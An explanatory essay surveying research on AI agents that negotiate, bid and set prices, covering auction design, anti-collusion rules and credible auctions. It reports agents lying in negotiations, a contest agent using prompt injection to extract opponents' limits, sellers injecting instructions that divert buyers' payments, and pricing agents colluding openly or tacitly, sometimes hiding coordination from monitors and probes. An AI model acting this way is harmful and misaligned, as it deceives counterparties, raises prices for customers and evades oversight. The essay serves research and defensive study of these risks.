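These negotiations were simulations, so nobody received the goods. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees let Claude agents buy and sell their real belongings. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes, and the agents then negotiated without further human involvement. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

Anthropic ran the market four times but carried out the deals from only one run, in which every agent used Claude Opus 4.5. In two of the other runs, each person had an even chance of being represented by the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, and people with Opus made about two more deals on average. Across all four runs, an Opus agent sold the same item for $2.68 more than a Haiku agent and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. These differences were substantial, given the median price of $12. One broken folding bike sold to the same buyer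 for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did.

People hardly noticed, and a principal who can't tell that an agent is losing money has no reason to replace it. On a scale where 4 meant that a deal was fair to both sides, people rated Opus deals 4.05 on average and Haiku deals 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku, a split that could easily be due to chance.

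Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference once Anthropic accounted for people's asking prices. But the participants were volunteers trading with colleagues, and Anthropic didn't set out to make the market competitive. Agents that bargain for rival companies might have more reason to deceive each other.

### Lies and hidden instructions

An agent can get a better price without deception, by opening high and conceding slowly. But many models also lie. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui et al., 2026) tested models on cases from a business-school negotiation course. Gemini 3 Pro had a lie rate of about 40%, GPT-5.2 about 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 about 32%. xAI's models had rates in the single digits or low double digits. Comparing only the final deals would not show these differences.

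Agents can also manipulate each other in ways that wouldn't work on people. Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, held a competition at MIT in which 278 people wrote instructions for negotiating agents. The agents carried out 180,098 negotiations, including furniture sales, rental contracts and job offers. Agents instructed to be warm did better overall because they reached more deals. Assertive agents got better terms when they reached a deal, but their negotiations broke down more often.

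One participant's agent used prompt injection, which is putting instructions to another model in a message the model is supposed to treat as information. The injected text made opposing agents reveal what they were prepared to offer. If they later proposed anything worse, the attacker asked, "how am I supposed to do that?" In an earlier version of the paper, based on about 120,000 negotiations, this agent ranked first for value claimed. Walsh explains in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that a person would probably recognise such a request as inappropriate, but language models are designed to follow instructions.

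The attacker didn't win the competition, because the overall ranking also counted the other side's satisfaction, on which the attacker was in the bottom 4%. In a one-off sale, nobody would collect such a rating, so the attack would carry no such penalty. The agent with the best overall results analysed its goals and possible concessions before it negotiated, and its instructions included safeguards against revealing that analysis. It reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations and ranked in the top 7% for value claimed.

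Sellers can also use manipulation to attract customers before any bargaining begins. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) is a simulated market in which customers' agents choose between businesses such as restaurants. Some sellers invented awards or customer numbers, warned of safety problems at their competitors, or injected instructions. None of these tactics affected agents using Claude Sonnet 4, but prompt injection led agents using GPT-4o and two smaller models to send all their payments to the manipulative seller. Deceptive Agent Cards exploit the same weakness, since a language model reads them too.

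An agent that compares several sources has a better chance of detecting a lie. Anthropic tested this with a listener that made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, based on reports from four scouts. The scouts' reports overlapped, and one scout lied at a fixed rate. Nobody told the listener that a scout might be unreliable, but it could find the liar by noticing which reports contradicted the others. At higher lying rates, Mythos 5's accuracy as the listener stayed near 85%, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%.

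Comparing sources can expose a lie about the condition of a bike or how fast a road is, but not a lie about what something is worth to another principal. A buyer's agent can still protect itself by comparing the seller's price with its own principal's limit and with prices elsewhere, instead of relying on what the seller says about its costs.

### Typed offers over A2A

Another way to protect agents is to restrict what they can send each other. A2A specifies how agents exchange messages but doesn't define what makes a bargain fair or efficient. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) propose adding bargaining rules to A2A. An agent sends a typed offer instead of free text. The offer has fixed fields for the turn number, the proposed shares and the deadline.

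A program between the agents can check each message before delivering it. It returns messages that break a rule, such as an offer that refers to an expired deadline. If an offer is worse for its sender than the sender's previous one, the program delivers it with a warning, because the sender may be confused or making a concession.

Albayaydh and Zhao tested this with two agents that had to divide 100 units each of two goods, A and B. The first agent valued a unit of A at 2 points and a unit of B at 1, and the second agent had the opposite values. The best division gives each agent all of the good it prefers, for a total of 400 points. Splitting both goods equally seems fair but is worth only 300 points, or 75% of the best total.

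Each result in the table comes from 30 trials. Efficiency is the share of the best total, averaged over the trials that ended in agreement.

| Model | Messages | Agreement | Efficiency | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Free text | 90% | 75.3% | 10.2 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Typed offers | 100% | 75.8% | 15.2 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Typed offers, checked | 100% | 78.2% | 8.3 points |
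| Llama 4 Scout | Free text | 93.3% | 76.1% | 9.3 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | Typed offers | 100% | 83.5% | 6.6 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | Typed offers, checked | 100% | 82.8% | 5.8 points |

Typed offers made agreement slightly more common, but part of the difference came from a counting error. The researchers read the three free-text negotiations that Llama 3.1 had apparently failed and found that the software had missed an agreement in two of them. Counting those two, the agreement rate is about 97%. Typed offers let both sides and the payment system detect when a deal exists.

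Efficiency rose clearly only for Llama 4 Scout, and the increase came from the typed offers, not the checks. Llama 3.1 did little better than an equal split in any condition. The checks made Llama 3.1's results more consistent, but the change for Llama 4 Scout was small enough to be chance. The sample of 30 trials was modest, and the results may not apply to stronger agents or to agents built on different models, because both models were small by 2026 standards, came from one family, and negotiated only with copies of themselves.

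The checks can detect a message in the wrong form or at the wrong time, but they can't detect a false claim in the right form, and a larger study wouldn't remove this limit. If the protocol also lets agents send free text, an agent can still use it to persuade other agents or inject instructions.

### Bids that should be honest

Bargaining gives agents a reason to hide their true values, so it's hard to tell a mistake from a tactic. A second-price auction is a better test because honesty is a dominant strategy, as it is under Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanisms in general. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Albayaydh and Zhao ran such an auction with three bidders, whose highest valuation of the item was 90. Bidders committed to their bids before revealing them, to prevent late changes.

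With Llama 4 Scout, this bidder bid exactly 90 in all 30 trials. With Llama 3.1, it did so in only one of 30, and its bids ranged from 75 to 100, but the right bidder won every time with both models. In the paper's example, the other two bidders value the item at 40 and 65. If they bid honestly, any bid above 65 wins at a price of 65, so bidding 75 or 100 instead of 90 doesn't change the winner or the price.

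The same bids could be costly against closer competition. If a rival bid 80, an agent that bid 75 would miss a gain of 10. If a rival bid 95, an agent that bid 100 would win and pay 5 more than the item was worth. An operator that checks only whether the right bidder won could therefore miss a weakness that matters later, such as when a principal switches to another model.

Changing how an auction presents choices can reduce such mistakes. Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, compared sealed bids with an auction in which the price rises and each agent decides at every step whether to stay in. The last agent left wins at the price where its final rival dropped out, so both formats use the same rule for who wins and what they pay. The table shows the average difference between an agent's bid and its true value. True values were between $0 and $49.

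| Model | Sealed bid | Rising price |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −$0.50 | −$0.10 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −$1.60 | −$1.20 |
| GPT-4o | −$3.30 | −$0.50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −$5.30 | −$0.30 |

In a rising-price auction, the agent doesn't need to consider every possible set of rival bids. Suppose an item is worth $30 to it. When the price is $20, dropping out guarantees a gain of zero, while staying in until $30 can't lead to a loss. Above $30, staying in can only lead to a loss or a gain of zero. Economists call such a mechanism obviously strategy-proof, meaning that whenever an agent could depart from the honest strategy, the worst result of following it is at least as good as the best result of departing.

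In a separate test, agents ranked schools under a mechanism that gave them no reason to misreport. Briefly explaining why honesty was safe also helped, reducing the average error in the rankings from 4.2% to 0.2%. Asking agents to think about their opponents' beliefs made their choices worse overall. The researchers deliberately chose older models that still made mistakes. More capable models were already close to honest, so these changes could improve little.

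*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about mechanisms that match people with places. Strategy-proof rules usually lead agents to report truthfully, though how reliably depends on the model and the prompt. The agents also followed the designer's intentions more closely than people do.

### Preferences that depend on the prompt

Guo's doctoral thesis, *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), makes the stronger claim that VCG itself fails for language-model agents. The same model's preference between outcomes can change with the prompt. According to Guo's theorem, this means there is always some combination of prompts under which an agent can gain by lying.

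The proof compares the outcome *a*, which the mechanism chooses if the agent is honest, with the outcome *a*′, which it chooses if the agent reports the preferences it would have had under another prompt. Let *D* be how much more the agent values *a* than *a*′ under its actual prompt, and let *α* be how much more the other agents value *a* than *a*′ in total. Under VCG, lying changes what the agent has left after paying by

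−(*D* + *α*).

The mechanism chose *a* because *a* has the highest total value, so *D* + *α* can't be negative and the lie can't help. Guo's thesis reverses the sign of the VCG payment, so it gets a change of *α* − *D*, which can be positive. Its formula charges agents for the benefits they bring to others and pays them for the harm they cause.

The thesis's payment formula has the wrong sign, an error unrelated to prompts. At the crossroads, a van that falsely reports a delay cost of 70 cents goes ahead of the taxi, which loses 60 cents as a result. Under VCG, the van pays 60 cents to save only 20. Under the thesis's formula, it receives 60 cents, so lying would be profitable for any bidder, including a person whose preferences never change. Correcting the sign removes the proof's counterexample.

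Prompts can still affect what an agent reports. Suppose the taxi company always loses 60 cents from a delay, but its agent reports 15 cents after a prompt that emphasises saving money. The van, which would lose 20 cents from a delay, goes first. The taxi company loses 60 cents, when an honest report would have let its car cross first for a payment of 20 cents. Honesty is still the taxi company's best strategy under VCG, but its agent didn't follow it, so the total cost of delay rose.

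Researchers can tell the two kinds of failure apart by keeping the principal's value fixed and changing only the wording. Zhu, Shah and Parkes gave each agent its value as a number and then varied the explanation of the rules. The bids changed although the values and the payment rule did not. The agents therefore failed to represent fixed preferences faithfully, though a clearer mechanism made the task easier.

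An agent often has to estimate how much its user values an item, which adds another source of error. In Project Deal, one agent bought its user a snowboard identical to one he already owned, a mistake that a strategy-proof auction wouldn't have prevented.

Sometimes different prompts do reflect different preferences. Guo's example is a compliance assistant that serves a financial institution, its regulators and its auditors. The institution prefers lenient interpretations of the rules, and the regulators prefer strict ones. This case is better understood as three principals using the same model than as one agent with inconsistent preferences. A mechanism can treat them as three participants, each with its own report, if it keeps their prompts separate.

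The separation matters because VCG assumes that participants can't change one another's reports. If the van's agent can inject an instruction that makes the taxi's agent report 10 cents instead of 60, the van goes first and pays only 10 cents. A protocol can make this harder by accepting numbers from bidders and not passing one bidder's text to another.

A principal can reduce the risk further by using the language model only to estimate what the slot is worth. In a second-price auction, a simple program can submit that estimate as the bid, because no tactical decision remains. When the taxi and the van bargain only with each other, this approach works with a fixed price of 50 cents but loses a quarter of the possible gains. If the price is negotiable, someone still has to decide how far the opening offer should be from the slot's true value.

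## Collusion between agents with different owners

Suppose agents for three companies bid for a slot in a road operator's second-price auction. The slot is worth 90 cents to company A, 65 cents to company B and 40 cents to company C. If all three agents bid honestly, A wins and pays 65 cents. If B agrees to stay out, A pays 40 cents and can share the 25 cents it saves with B. The road operator receives 25 cents less.

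Strategy-proofness makes this bidding ring more stable. A's agent still bids 90 cents, so B can't gain by breaking its promise, because winning would mean paying 90 cents for a slot worth 65 to B. If winners paid their own bids, the ring would be less stable. A would bid just over 40 cents, say 41, to benefit from the deal, and B could then bid 42 and gain 23 cents, about twice its share of the savings.

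A minimum price limits what a ring can take. With a minimum of 60 cents, A and B would save only 5 cents. But the slot would go unused whenever nobody valued it at 60 cents or more.

### Rules that hold against groups

A stronger form of group strategy-proofness rules out any joint misreport that helps at least one member and hurts none. The second-price auction fails this test even if the companies can't pay each other, because B loses nothing by staying out. *Collusion-proof Auction Design using Side Information* (2025) describes a stricter standard, which assumes that group members can exchange money and items as if they were a single bidder. A rule meets it only if no group can raise its total gain by colluding. A weaker version covers only groups up to a certain size.

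Such protection usually reduces efficiency. For example, the operator could offer one randomly chosen company the slot for 50 cents, with no resale. If that company declines, nobody gets the slot. The other companies' reports don't affect the outcome, so a ring gains nothing by misreporting them. But C would decline, so the expected value is (90 + 65 + 0)/3, or about 52 cents instead of 90. *Bribeproof mechanisms for two-values domains* (2015) shows that a rule can sometimes do better if each agent has only two possible types, such as a high or a low cost.

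Other rules protect against particular kinds of ring. Under VCG, two companies that would lose if they bid honestly can sometimes win together by inflating their bids, just as one company could by entering its two lorries under separate names. *Designing Coalition-Proof Reverse Auctions over Continuous Goods* (2017) proves that core-selecting payments make collusion by losing bidders unprofitable in auctions where sellers compete to supply a buyer. In the lorry example, the winners would have to pay at least the rival's 12 cents between them for slots worth 10 cents.

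This rule isn't strategy-proof, because each winner can bid low and leave the other to cover more of the total. It also doesn't prevent collusion between A and B, since the operator never sees B's true value.

*Is Collusion-Proof Procurement Expensive?* (2015) describes an auction in which bidders name their partners as well as their costs. The design is efficient and gives rings of colluding bidders no reason to lie. But a ring will declare itself only if it does at least as well as it would by hiding. If A and B can get the slot for 40 cents by hiding their deal, the operator can't charge them more than that when they disclose it.

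### When coordination harms others

Suppose the operator changes the random offer so that if one company declines, the next in line can buy the slot for 50 cents. B is first in line and A is second. B would gain 15 cents by buying the slot and A would gain 40, so A pays B 20 cents to decline. Both companies benefit, the operator still receives 50 cents, and C didn't want the slot at that price. The rule fails the strict test even though nobody loses anything and the slot goes to the company that values it most.

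Whether coordination counts as collusion depends on its effect on everyone else. Suppose two delivery companies' agents agree to take turns using the early slot. If slots are free and nobody else wants them, this saves both companies time. If the operator auctions the slots, the same agreement is bid rotation, a common form of cartel, and the operator loses revenue. A program that reads only the agents' messages can't distinguish the two cases.

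*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) distinguishes explicit collusion, which involves communication or an agreement, from tacit collusion, in which competitors watch and match each other's moves. Both can cost customers the same amount, but competition law has mostly targeted agreements, and with tacit collusion there may be no agreement to find.

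Repeated contact makes tacit collusion possible. Suppose two taxi fleets set their fares every day. Each earns $10,000 a day if both keep fares high and $6,000 if they compete. A fleet that undercuts the other earns $14,000 that day, but the other fleet responds by competing from then on. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, analyse a model of this kind. High fares last only if both fleets give tomorrow's profit a weight, relative to today's, of at least

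(*D* − *H*) / (*D* − *N*),

where *D* is the profit from undercutting, *H* the profit when both fares are high, and *N* the profit under competition. Here the threshold is 4/8, or 0.5. If the other fleet detects undercutting only with probability *ρ*, the threshold becomes

(*D* − *H*) / (*D* − *H* + *ρ*(*H* − *N*)).

With a one-in-four chance of detection, the minimum discount factor for collusion rises to 0.8. Agents that can't see each other's prices clearly must therefore put more weight on future profits to keep prices high.

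### Pricing experiments

Economists first observed this behaviour in much simpler programs. In 2020, Calvano and colleagues simulated sellers that used Q-learning, a method of finding profitable prices by trial and error. Garra (2026) recounts in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* that the programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating. There is also evidence from a real market. According to *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), profit margins on petrol in Germany rose after both firms in a local market adopted pricing software, but not when only one did.

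Language models can set prices immediately, without the long training that Q-learning programs often need. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds. The agents could see each other's past prices but couldn't send messages, and they were instructed only to pursue long-run profit. Prices still ended up above the competitive level.

Fish and colleagues tested whether fear of retaliation was one cause by restarting finished simulations from an earlier point and replacing an agent's notes with text about avoiding a price war. The agent then set a higher price than it had originally.

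Small changes in the instructions also affected prices. Garra repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1. When a prompt told agents to avoid actions that undermine profitability, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price. When another prompt mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales, only 29% did. A company could therefore raise prices through its choice of wording without intending to collude.

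Anthropic ran a similar game with three to eight agents, each trying to maximise its own profit and paying the same wholesale price. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately. In the first round, one agent wrote that a price war "just burns everyone's margin" and offered to help divide up the market. By the third round, the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic removed all direct channels, the agents matched each other's prices to the penny through a public board of listings.

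The size of the markup is better evidence of collusion than matching prices. Sellers with identical costs and products would charge the same price even if they competed hard, but that price would be close to cost.

Communication made more difference in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025). Sellers that could exchange messages asked for high and increasingly similar prices. Sellers without messages stopped pricing above the competitive level after the first ten of 30 rounds. But the communicating sellers made less total profit, presumably because buyers rejected many of their high prices early on.

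The number of sellers matters too. Keppo and colleagues tested groups of two to five agents that ran the same DeepSeek model and valued future profits highly. Each unit cost the sellers $1. The researchers compared every group with $1.47, the competitive price for two sellers, but the competitive price should fall as the number of sellers grows. The last two columns of the table apply the paper's demand formula to each number of sellers.

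| Sellers | Average price | Markup over $1.47 | Competitive price for this number | Markup over that price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.80 | 22% | $1.47 | 22% |
| 3 | $2.00 | 36% | $1.37 | 46% |
| 4 | $1.63 | 11% | $1.33 | 23% |
| 5 | $1.51 | 3% | $1.31 | 15% |

Three agents charged $2, exactly what a single owner of all three businesses would charge, although they may have chosen it because it is a round number. Markups fell as more sellers joined but were still well above zero with five. Prices in the largest groups did not settle within 1,000 rounds, so the markups in those groups may partly reflect unstable prices.

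Using different kinds of software also reduced collusion. When a language model faced a Q-learning program, prices stayed within 8% of the competitive level. But pairing the model with a smaller version of itself hardly lowered prices, because the smaller model learned to follow the larger one. Companies that buy different sizes of the same model may therefore still end up colluding.

### Measuring collusion as regret

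Researchers can judge collusion on prices against the competitive price, but a shared calendar or a task list has no such benchmark. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) instead compares the agents' choices with the group's stated objective. Its agents divide up software tasks, schedule meetings or manage hospital patients and supplies. The group's regret is the value of the best possible set of choices minus the value of the set the agents chose.

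High regret could simply mean that the agents are bad at the task. To find out whether some of them benefited at the others' expense, the researchers also calculate how much better each agent could have done by changing only its own choice. A coalition's advantage is

(average regret of the other agents) − (average regret of the coalition).

Suppose six agents choose tasks, and two of them share a private channel. If each of those two could have done 1 point better and each of the other four 3 points better, the pair's advantage is 2 points. A language model separately rates how collusive the messages look, from 0 to 5.

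In the main experiment, the researchers gave two agents a private channel without suggesting that they collude. The pair's advantage rose with 11 of the 19 models tested, but chance alone would produce a rise in about half of them, and the average increase of 0.31 points was too small to distinguish from zero. The rating of collusion in what the agents wrote rose by 0.51 points, a much clearer result.

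GPT-4.1 mini may be an exception. The pair's advantage rose by 2.18 points over 50 paired runs with this model. The researchers chose it for the longer test because it had already shown a large increase, so they treat the result as exploratory.

Even the higher ratings are hard to interpret. In one private channel, an agent tells its partner which task it will take and suggests that they "avoid duplicates". Colleagues might say the same thing, and avoiding duplicates would help the whole group unless the pair was keeping the best tasks for itself.

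When the researchers told the pair to maximise its joint reward, the advantage rose with 15 of 19 models, and the messages became much more openly collusive. But agents often failed to carry out their plans, a pattern the researchers call "collusion on paper". In one test, Kimi K2 agents gained little even when they chose before everyone else, because they overlooked better tasks that were still available. An operator might still want to respond to such a plan, since a more capable model might carry it out.

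Coalitions also did better when a member controlled a resource. In the hospital setting, coalitions that included the agent that distributed supplies achieved their aims more reliably than coalitions of individual departments.

This method requires knowing each outcome's true value to each agent. Nakamura and colleagues set those values themselves, but a road operator sees only the values that agents report. In the auction with A, B and C, B's absence would produce no regret because, according to the bids the operator received, A was the right winner and paid the right price.

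### Making collusion harder to sustain

Sealed bids are a common defence. Idowu and colleagues cite the economist Paul Klemperer's argument that rising-price auctions let bidders signal to each other and punish cheats immediately. With sealed bids, a ring member can cheat before the others notice. But this helps only if cheating is profitable, and it isn't for B when the winner pays the second-highest bid. An operator could make winners pay their own bids, but the auction would no longer be strategy-proof. A rising price helped language-model agents bid close to their true values, so the format that agents understand most easily may also be the most vulnerable to rings.

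Sealed bids also deter collusion best in a one-off auction. When an intersection sells slots every few seconds, colluding companies have many chances to punish one that breaks their agreement. The operator could hide the winners and prices from earlier rounds, but honest bidders would then find it harder to check whether the operator had favoured someone.

Limiting agents to fixed message formats can stop them from openly negotiating prices, and the double-auction experiment suggests that this sometimes matters a lot. The restriction is less useful when prices are visible, as on Anthropic's listings board, because agents can coordinate through the numbers they are allowed to send. It also blocks useful discussion. Agents sharing a token budget did far worse when they couldn't talk, and a fixed format might not let an agent offer to postpone a job until Friday.

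An operator can instead allow private messages and monitor them. Nakamura and colleagues had a language model read the private channel of two agents told to collude, and post any suspicious coordination on the public board. The pair's average advantage fell from 3.80 to 0.42 points. But the monitor had instructions to flag any private agreement about who would take which task, whether or not it harmed anyone. Colleagues may not much mind having a harmless agreement published, but rival companies might have good reasons to keep their plans private.

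Hiding past prices makes undercutting harder to detect. In experiments by Keppo and colleagues, two agents that could see each other's prices charged 22% more than the competitive level. When only one could see the other's prices, the markup fell to 7%. The agent that could not see prices kept its own steady, and the other undercut it. But with GPT-5-mini, the markup fell only from 57% to 42%, so hiding prices may do less to prevent collusion between more capable agents.

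Buyers also need price information to avoid paying too much. A regulator can try to remove only the information that mainly helps sellers. Idowu and colleagues describe a European case in which container shipping companies had to stop announcing price increases they weren't committed to making. Customers could still see the prices they would pay.

Random matching is meant to remove the threat of retaliation. If the operator pairs bidders at random and hides their identities, an agent that is undercut can't later find the one that did it. The pricing experiments above kept the same sellers together, so they don't show how well this works with language models. It could fail if agents running the same model all set high prices from the start, even without a threat of retaliation. The operator would also have to hide which company owns each vehicle, since two large fleets would meet repeatedly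 even if the same two vehicles never did.

Anonymity would prevent honest turn-taking as well, because an agent that gives way today couldn't expect the other agent to give way tomorrow. Karma avoids this problem because agents can spend their earned credits with any other agent.

### Penalties and rewards for reporting

A penalty can make high prices unprofitable even if the agents never agreed on them. Garra compared a warning in the prompt with automatic profit deductions that grew when prices stayed high. On a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price, agents with the more collusive prompt averaged 0.57 without intervention, 0.24 with the warning and 0.08 with the deductions. The agents didn't know the formula for the deductions and only saw their profits fall. Each combination of prompt and treatment had only seven runs.

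Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, found a larger difference between stating rules and enforcing them. Their agents chose how much of several products to supply, and could collude by dividing the markets among themselves. A written ban on collusion did not reliably reduce it. Severe collusion occurred in 50% of runs in the unregulated market, but in only 5.6% when the researchers published rules with automatic sanctions.

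Telling agents not to collude can work with some models. When Keppo and colleagues gave two GPT-5-mini agents this instruction, the agents' prices fell from 57% above the competitive level to 29% below it, barely above cost. But a company that profits from high prices has little reason to give its agent this instruction, and outsiders may be unable to check whether it has.

Setting penalties requires a reliable estimate of the competitive price. Garra could calculate it exactly because the demand formula and costs were part of the simulation. A real regulator that underestimated a seller's costs would penalize the seller for charging a competitive price.

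Under a leniency programme, the first cartel member to confess avoids punishment, so each member has to worry that another will confess first. In 2016, the European Commission fined a group of truck manufacturers €2.93 billion, but MAN, which had revealed the cartel, avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion. Idowu and colleagues suggest the same approach for agents, with immunity for the first to report collusion and hand over its logs, and smaller benefits for those that report later.

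This would probably work better against explicit agreements, since agents that only matched prices on a public board would have no agreement to report. A reward for reports could also encourage false accusations against competitors, or lead agents to report harmless swaps of slots. Idowu and colleagues warn more generally that harsh penalties may discourage legitimate cooperation. They point out that developers can modify and relaunch a punished agent at almost no cost, which is a reason to penalize the principal.

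### Detecting collusion

Regulators already use statistical tests to look for suspicious patterns in electricity markets and bidding for public contracts, such as competitors taking turns winning. These tests need only bids and prices, so they can cover agents whose messages and software are private. A company that discovers such a pattern can also adapt to avoid it.

Garra's results show how a plausible screen for collusion could mislead. Sellers that retaliate against price cuts should follow each other's prices, so a regulator might treat a strong response to a competitor's price as a sign of collusion. When the competitor's previous price was 10 cents higher, agents charged about 0.8 cents more under the prompt that led to high prices and about 1.7 cents more under the prompt that led to low prices. If anything, this screen would have cast more suspicion on the agents that were competing.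 Regulators therefore use such signals mainly to decide which companies to investigate further.

A monitor can't rely on agents' written reasoning alone to detect collusion. In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) tested this with nine language models in markets with two and three sellers. The most collusive model accurately reported that it intended to cooperate, but its written reasoning didn't match how it set prices. The model whose written reasoning best matched its pricing also kept prices above the competitive level, so honest reasoning doesn't imply competitive behaviour.

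Agents may also coordinate without mentioning it. Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, report that in one set of 229 collusive episodes, the agents mentioned their coordination in only two. The researchers therefore trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the models' internal activity during committee discussions in which some agents had instructions to collude. They then combined the scores of all the agents in a group, since a detector isn't told in advance which ones are colluding.

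The researchers tested the detectors on a card game in which colluding players hid signals in ordinary public messages. The best method for each of four models scored between 0.99 and 1.00. This score is the chance that a detector rates a random collusive game as more suspicious than a random honest one, so guessing would score 0.5. In one test, a Claude Sonnet monitor that read only the messages caught 11 of 20 collusive games, although it had seen examples from the probes' training data.

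The detectors worked less well when collusion emerged without instructions, the case that matters most for pricing agents. No single way of combining the scores was best in every setting. A detector's high score also doesn't determine where to set the alarm threshold. Rose and colleagues cite later work which found that when agents knew they were being monitored, probes still ranked them fairly well but could miss many more colluders at a fixed threshold.

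An operator would also need access to the internal activity of every company's model. All four models in the study have publicly available weights, but a company that rents a model over the internet usually can't see its internal activity. Even a company that runs its own model might refuse to share this activity, because it could reveal how much the company values a slot.

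## Who runs the protocol and how its rules are enforced

Most of the protocols described so far need an operator that follows its own rules, and the operator may have a reason not to. In the road operator's second-price auction, where companies A, B and C bid 90, 65 and 40 cents, A should pay 65 cents. But A can't see the other bids, so the operator can invent a bid of 89 cents, charge A that amount and keep the extra 24 cents.

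Real auctioneers have done much the same. *Credible Auctions* (Akbarpour and Li, 2020) quotes a trade newsletter's report that online advertising exchanges raised their minimum prices after receiving bids. It also notes that Christie's and Sotheby's may legally call out fake bids to make demand seem higher.

Publishing the price wouldn't necessarily expose the operator. If the operator announced that the slot had sold for 89 cents, B could assume that C had bid 89, and C could assume that B had. The companies could find out by comparing their bids, but that would also make it easier for them to form a ring. The operator of the program that checks A2A messages in Albayaydh and Zhao's experiment would have a similar advantage, since the program reads each offer before the other agent does.

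### Auctions in which the operator gains nothing by cheating

Akbarpour and Li assume that the operator talks to each bidder privately, and that a bidder learns only whether it won and what it must pay. They call a departure from the rules safe if everything each bidder sees could also have happened in an honest auction. Billing the winner 89 cents is safe, because that price would be correct if somebody else had bid 89. Billing the winner 91 cents isn't, because an honest operator never charges more than the winner's bid. An auction is credible if no safe departure would raise the operator's expected revenue.

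"Credible Auctions: A Trilemma" proves that no revenue-maximizing auction can be sealed-bid, strategy-proof and credible at once. Three familiar formats each have two of these properties when the minimum price is set to maximize revenue.

| Auction | Sealed-bid | Strategy-proof | Credible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest bidder pays its own bid | Yes | No | Yes |
| Highest bidder pays the second-highest bid | Yes | Yes | No |
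| Price rises until one bidder is left | No | Yes | Yes |

If A pays its own bid, an invented bid can't raise the price, but A has a reason to bid less than 90 cents. The second-price rule removes that reason by making A's payment depend on B's bid, but this lets the operator raise the payment by overstating B's bid.

A rising price works because it hides A's limit from the operator. When B drops out at 65 cents, the operator knows only that A would pay more than that. Suppose each company's value for the slot is equally likely to be anything up to a dollar, which makes the best minimum price 50 cents. If the operator pretends that B is still bidding and pushes the price to 75 cents, A stays in with probability 25/35, or about 71%. If A drops out, nobody is left to buy the slot. The operator can expect about 54 cents from pretending, but is certain to get 65 cents if it stops honestly.

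This protection is weaker at a crossroads than in the single auction that Akbarpour and Li analyse, because an operator that sells slots every few seconds could learn how high A usually bids. An auction with a rising price also takes many rounds of messages, and an approaching car may not have time for them.

The proof also assumes that only the winner pays and that the bidders' values are independent and follow the same known distribution, which must meet a technical condition. It covers only revenue-maximizing auctions, and the result fails without that restriction. For example, offering the slot for a fixed 50 cents to each company on a published list in turn has all three properties, since the companies can send sealed answers and the operator earns the same whichever of them buys. But if B is ahead of A on the list, B can get the slot even if A values it more.

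An operator with private information can cheat in more ways. *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang, 2025) shows that if only the seller knows how much the item is worth to it, even the revenue-maximizing first-price auction is no longer credible, though a rising-price auction still can be. The operator may also want something other than revenue. If it runs its own taxis, it can let one of them through and tell every other company that somebody bid more.

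### Committing to a bid before disclosing it

The operator can invent an 89-cent bid only because it sees A's 90-cent bid first. A commit-and-reveal auction removes this advantage in four steps.

1. A chooses its bid and a long random number, puts both through a hash function and sends the operator only the result, called a commitment.
2. At the deadline, the operator closes the list of commitments and sends it to all the bidders.
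3. Each bidder discloses its bid and random number, and the operator passes them on to the others.
4. The bidders hash the disclosed figures again and check them against the list. They can then work out the winner and the price for themselves.

Without the random number, the operator could hash every whole number of cents up to a dollar and see which result matched A's commitment. Nobody can change a bid after the deadline, because it is infeasible to find a different bid and random number with the same hash.

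Some other ways of making commitments need extra protection. *Credible, Truthful, and Two-Round (Optimal) Auctions via Cryptographic Commitments* (Ferreira and Weinberg, 2020) describes one that would let an attacker turn A's commitment into a commitment to a slightly higher bid without knowing A's bid. Combining this method with digital signatures prevents the attack.

The operator can still enter fake bidders before the deadline and decide later which of their bids to disclose. In an example from Ferreira and Weinberg, one real buyer is equally likely to value the item at $1 or $2, and the minimum price is $1. An honest operator earns $1. A dishonest one commits to a fake bid of $2 and waits for the buyer to disclose. If the buyer bid $2, the operator discloses the fake bid and charges $2. If the buyer bid $1, the operator keeps the fake bid hidden and charges $1. Its average revenue rises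 to $1.50.

Cancelling the auction whenever a bid stays hidden would let anybody sabotage it by committing to a bid and never revealing it. Restarting the auction would be no better, because the operator would already have seen the honest bids. In Ferreira and Weinberg's design, every bidder that doesn't reveal its bid pays a fine to the winner. With a fine of $1, hiding the fake bid earns the operator $1 from the buyer but costs it $1, so its average revenue falls back to $1. The fine has to go to the winner because an operator that collected its own fines would lose nothing. Bidders can deposit the money when they commit, preferably with somebody other than the operator.

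The required fine depends on how much the slot might be worth. If no company could value it at more than a dollar, a fine of slightly over a dollar is always enough. For many common distributions of bidders' values, a fine equal to the revenue-maximizing minimum price is enough, however many bidders there are. If values are spread evenly between zero and a dollar, that fine is 50 cents. Ferreira and Weinberg prove this even if the operator shows different bidders different lists of commitments.

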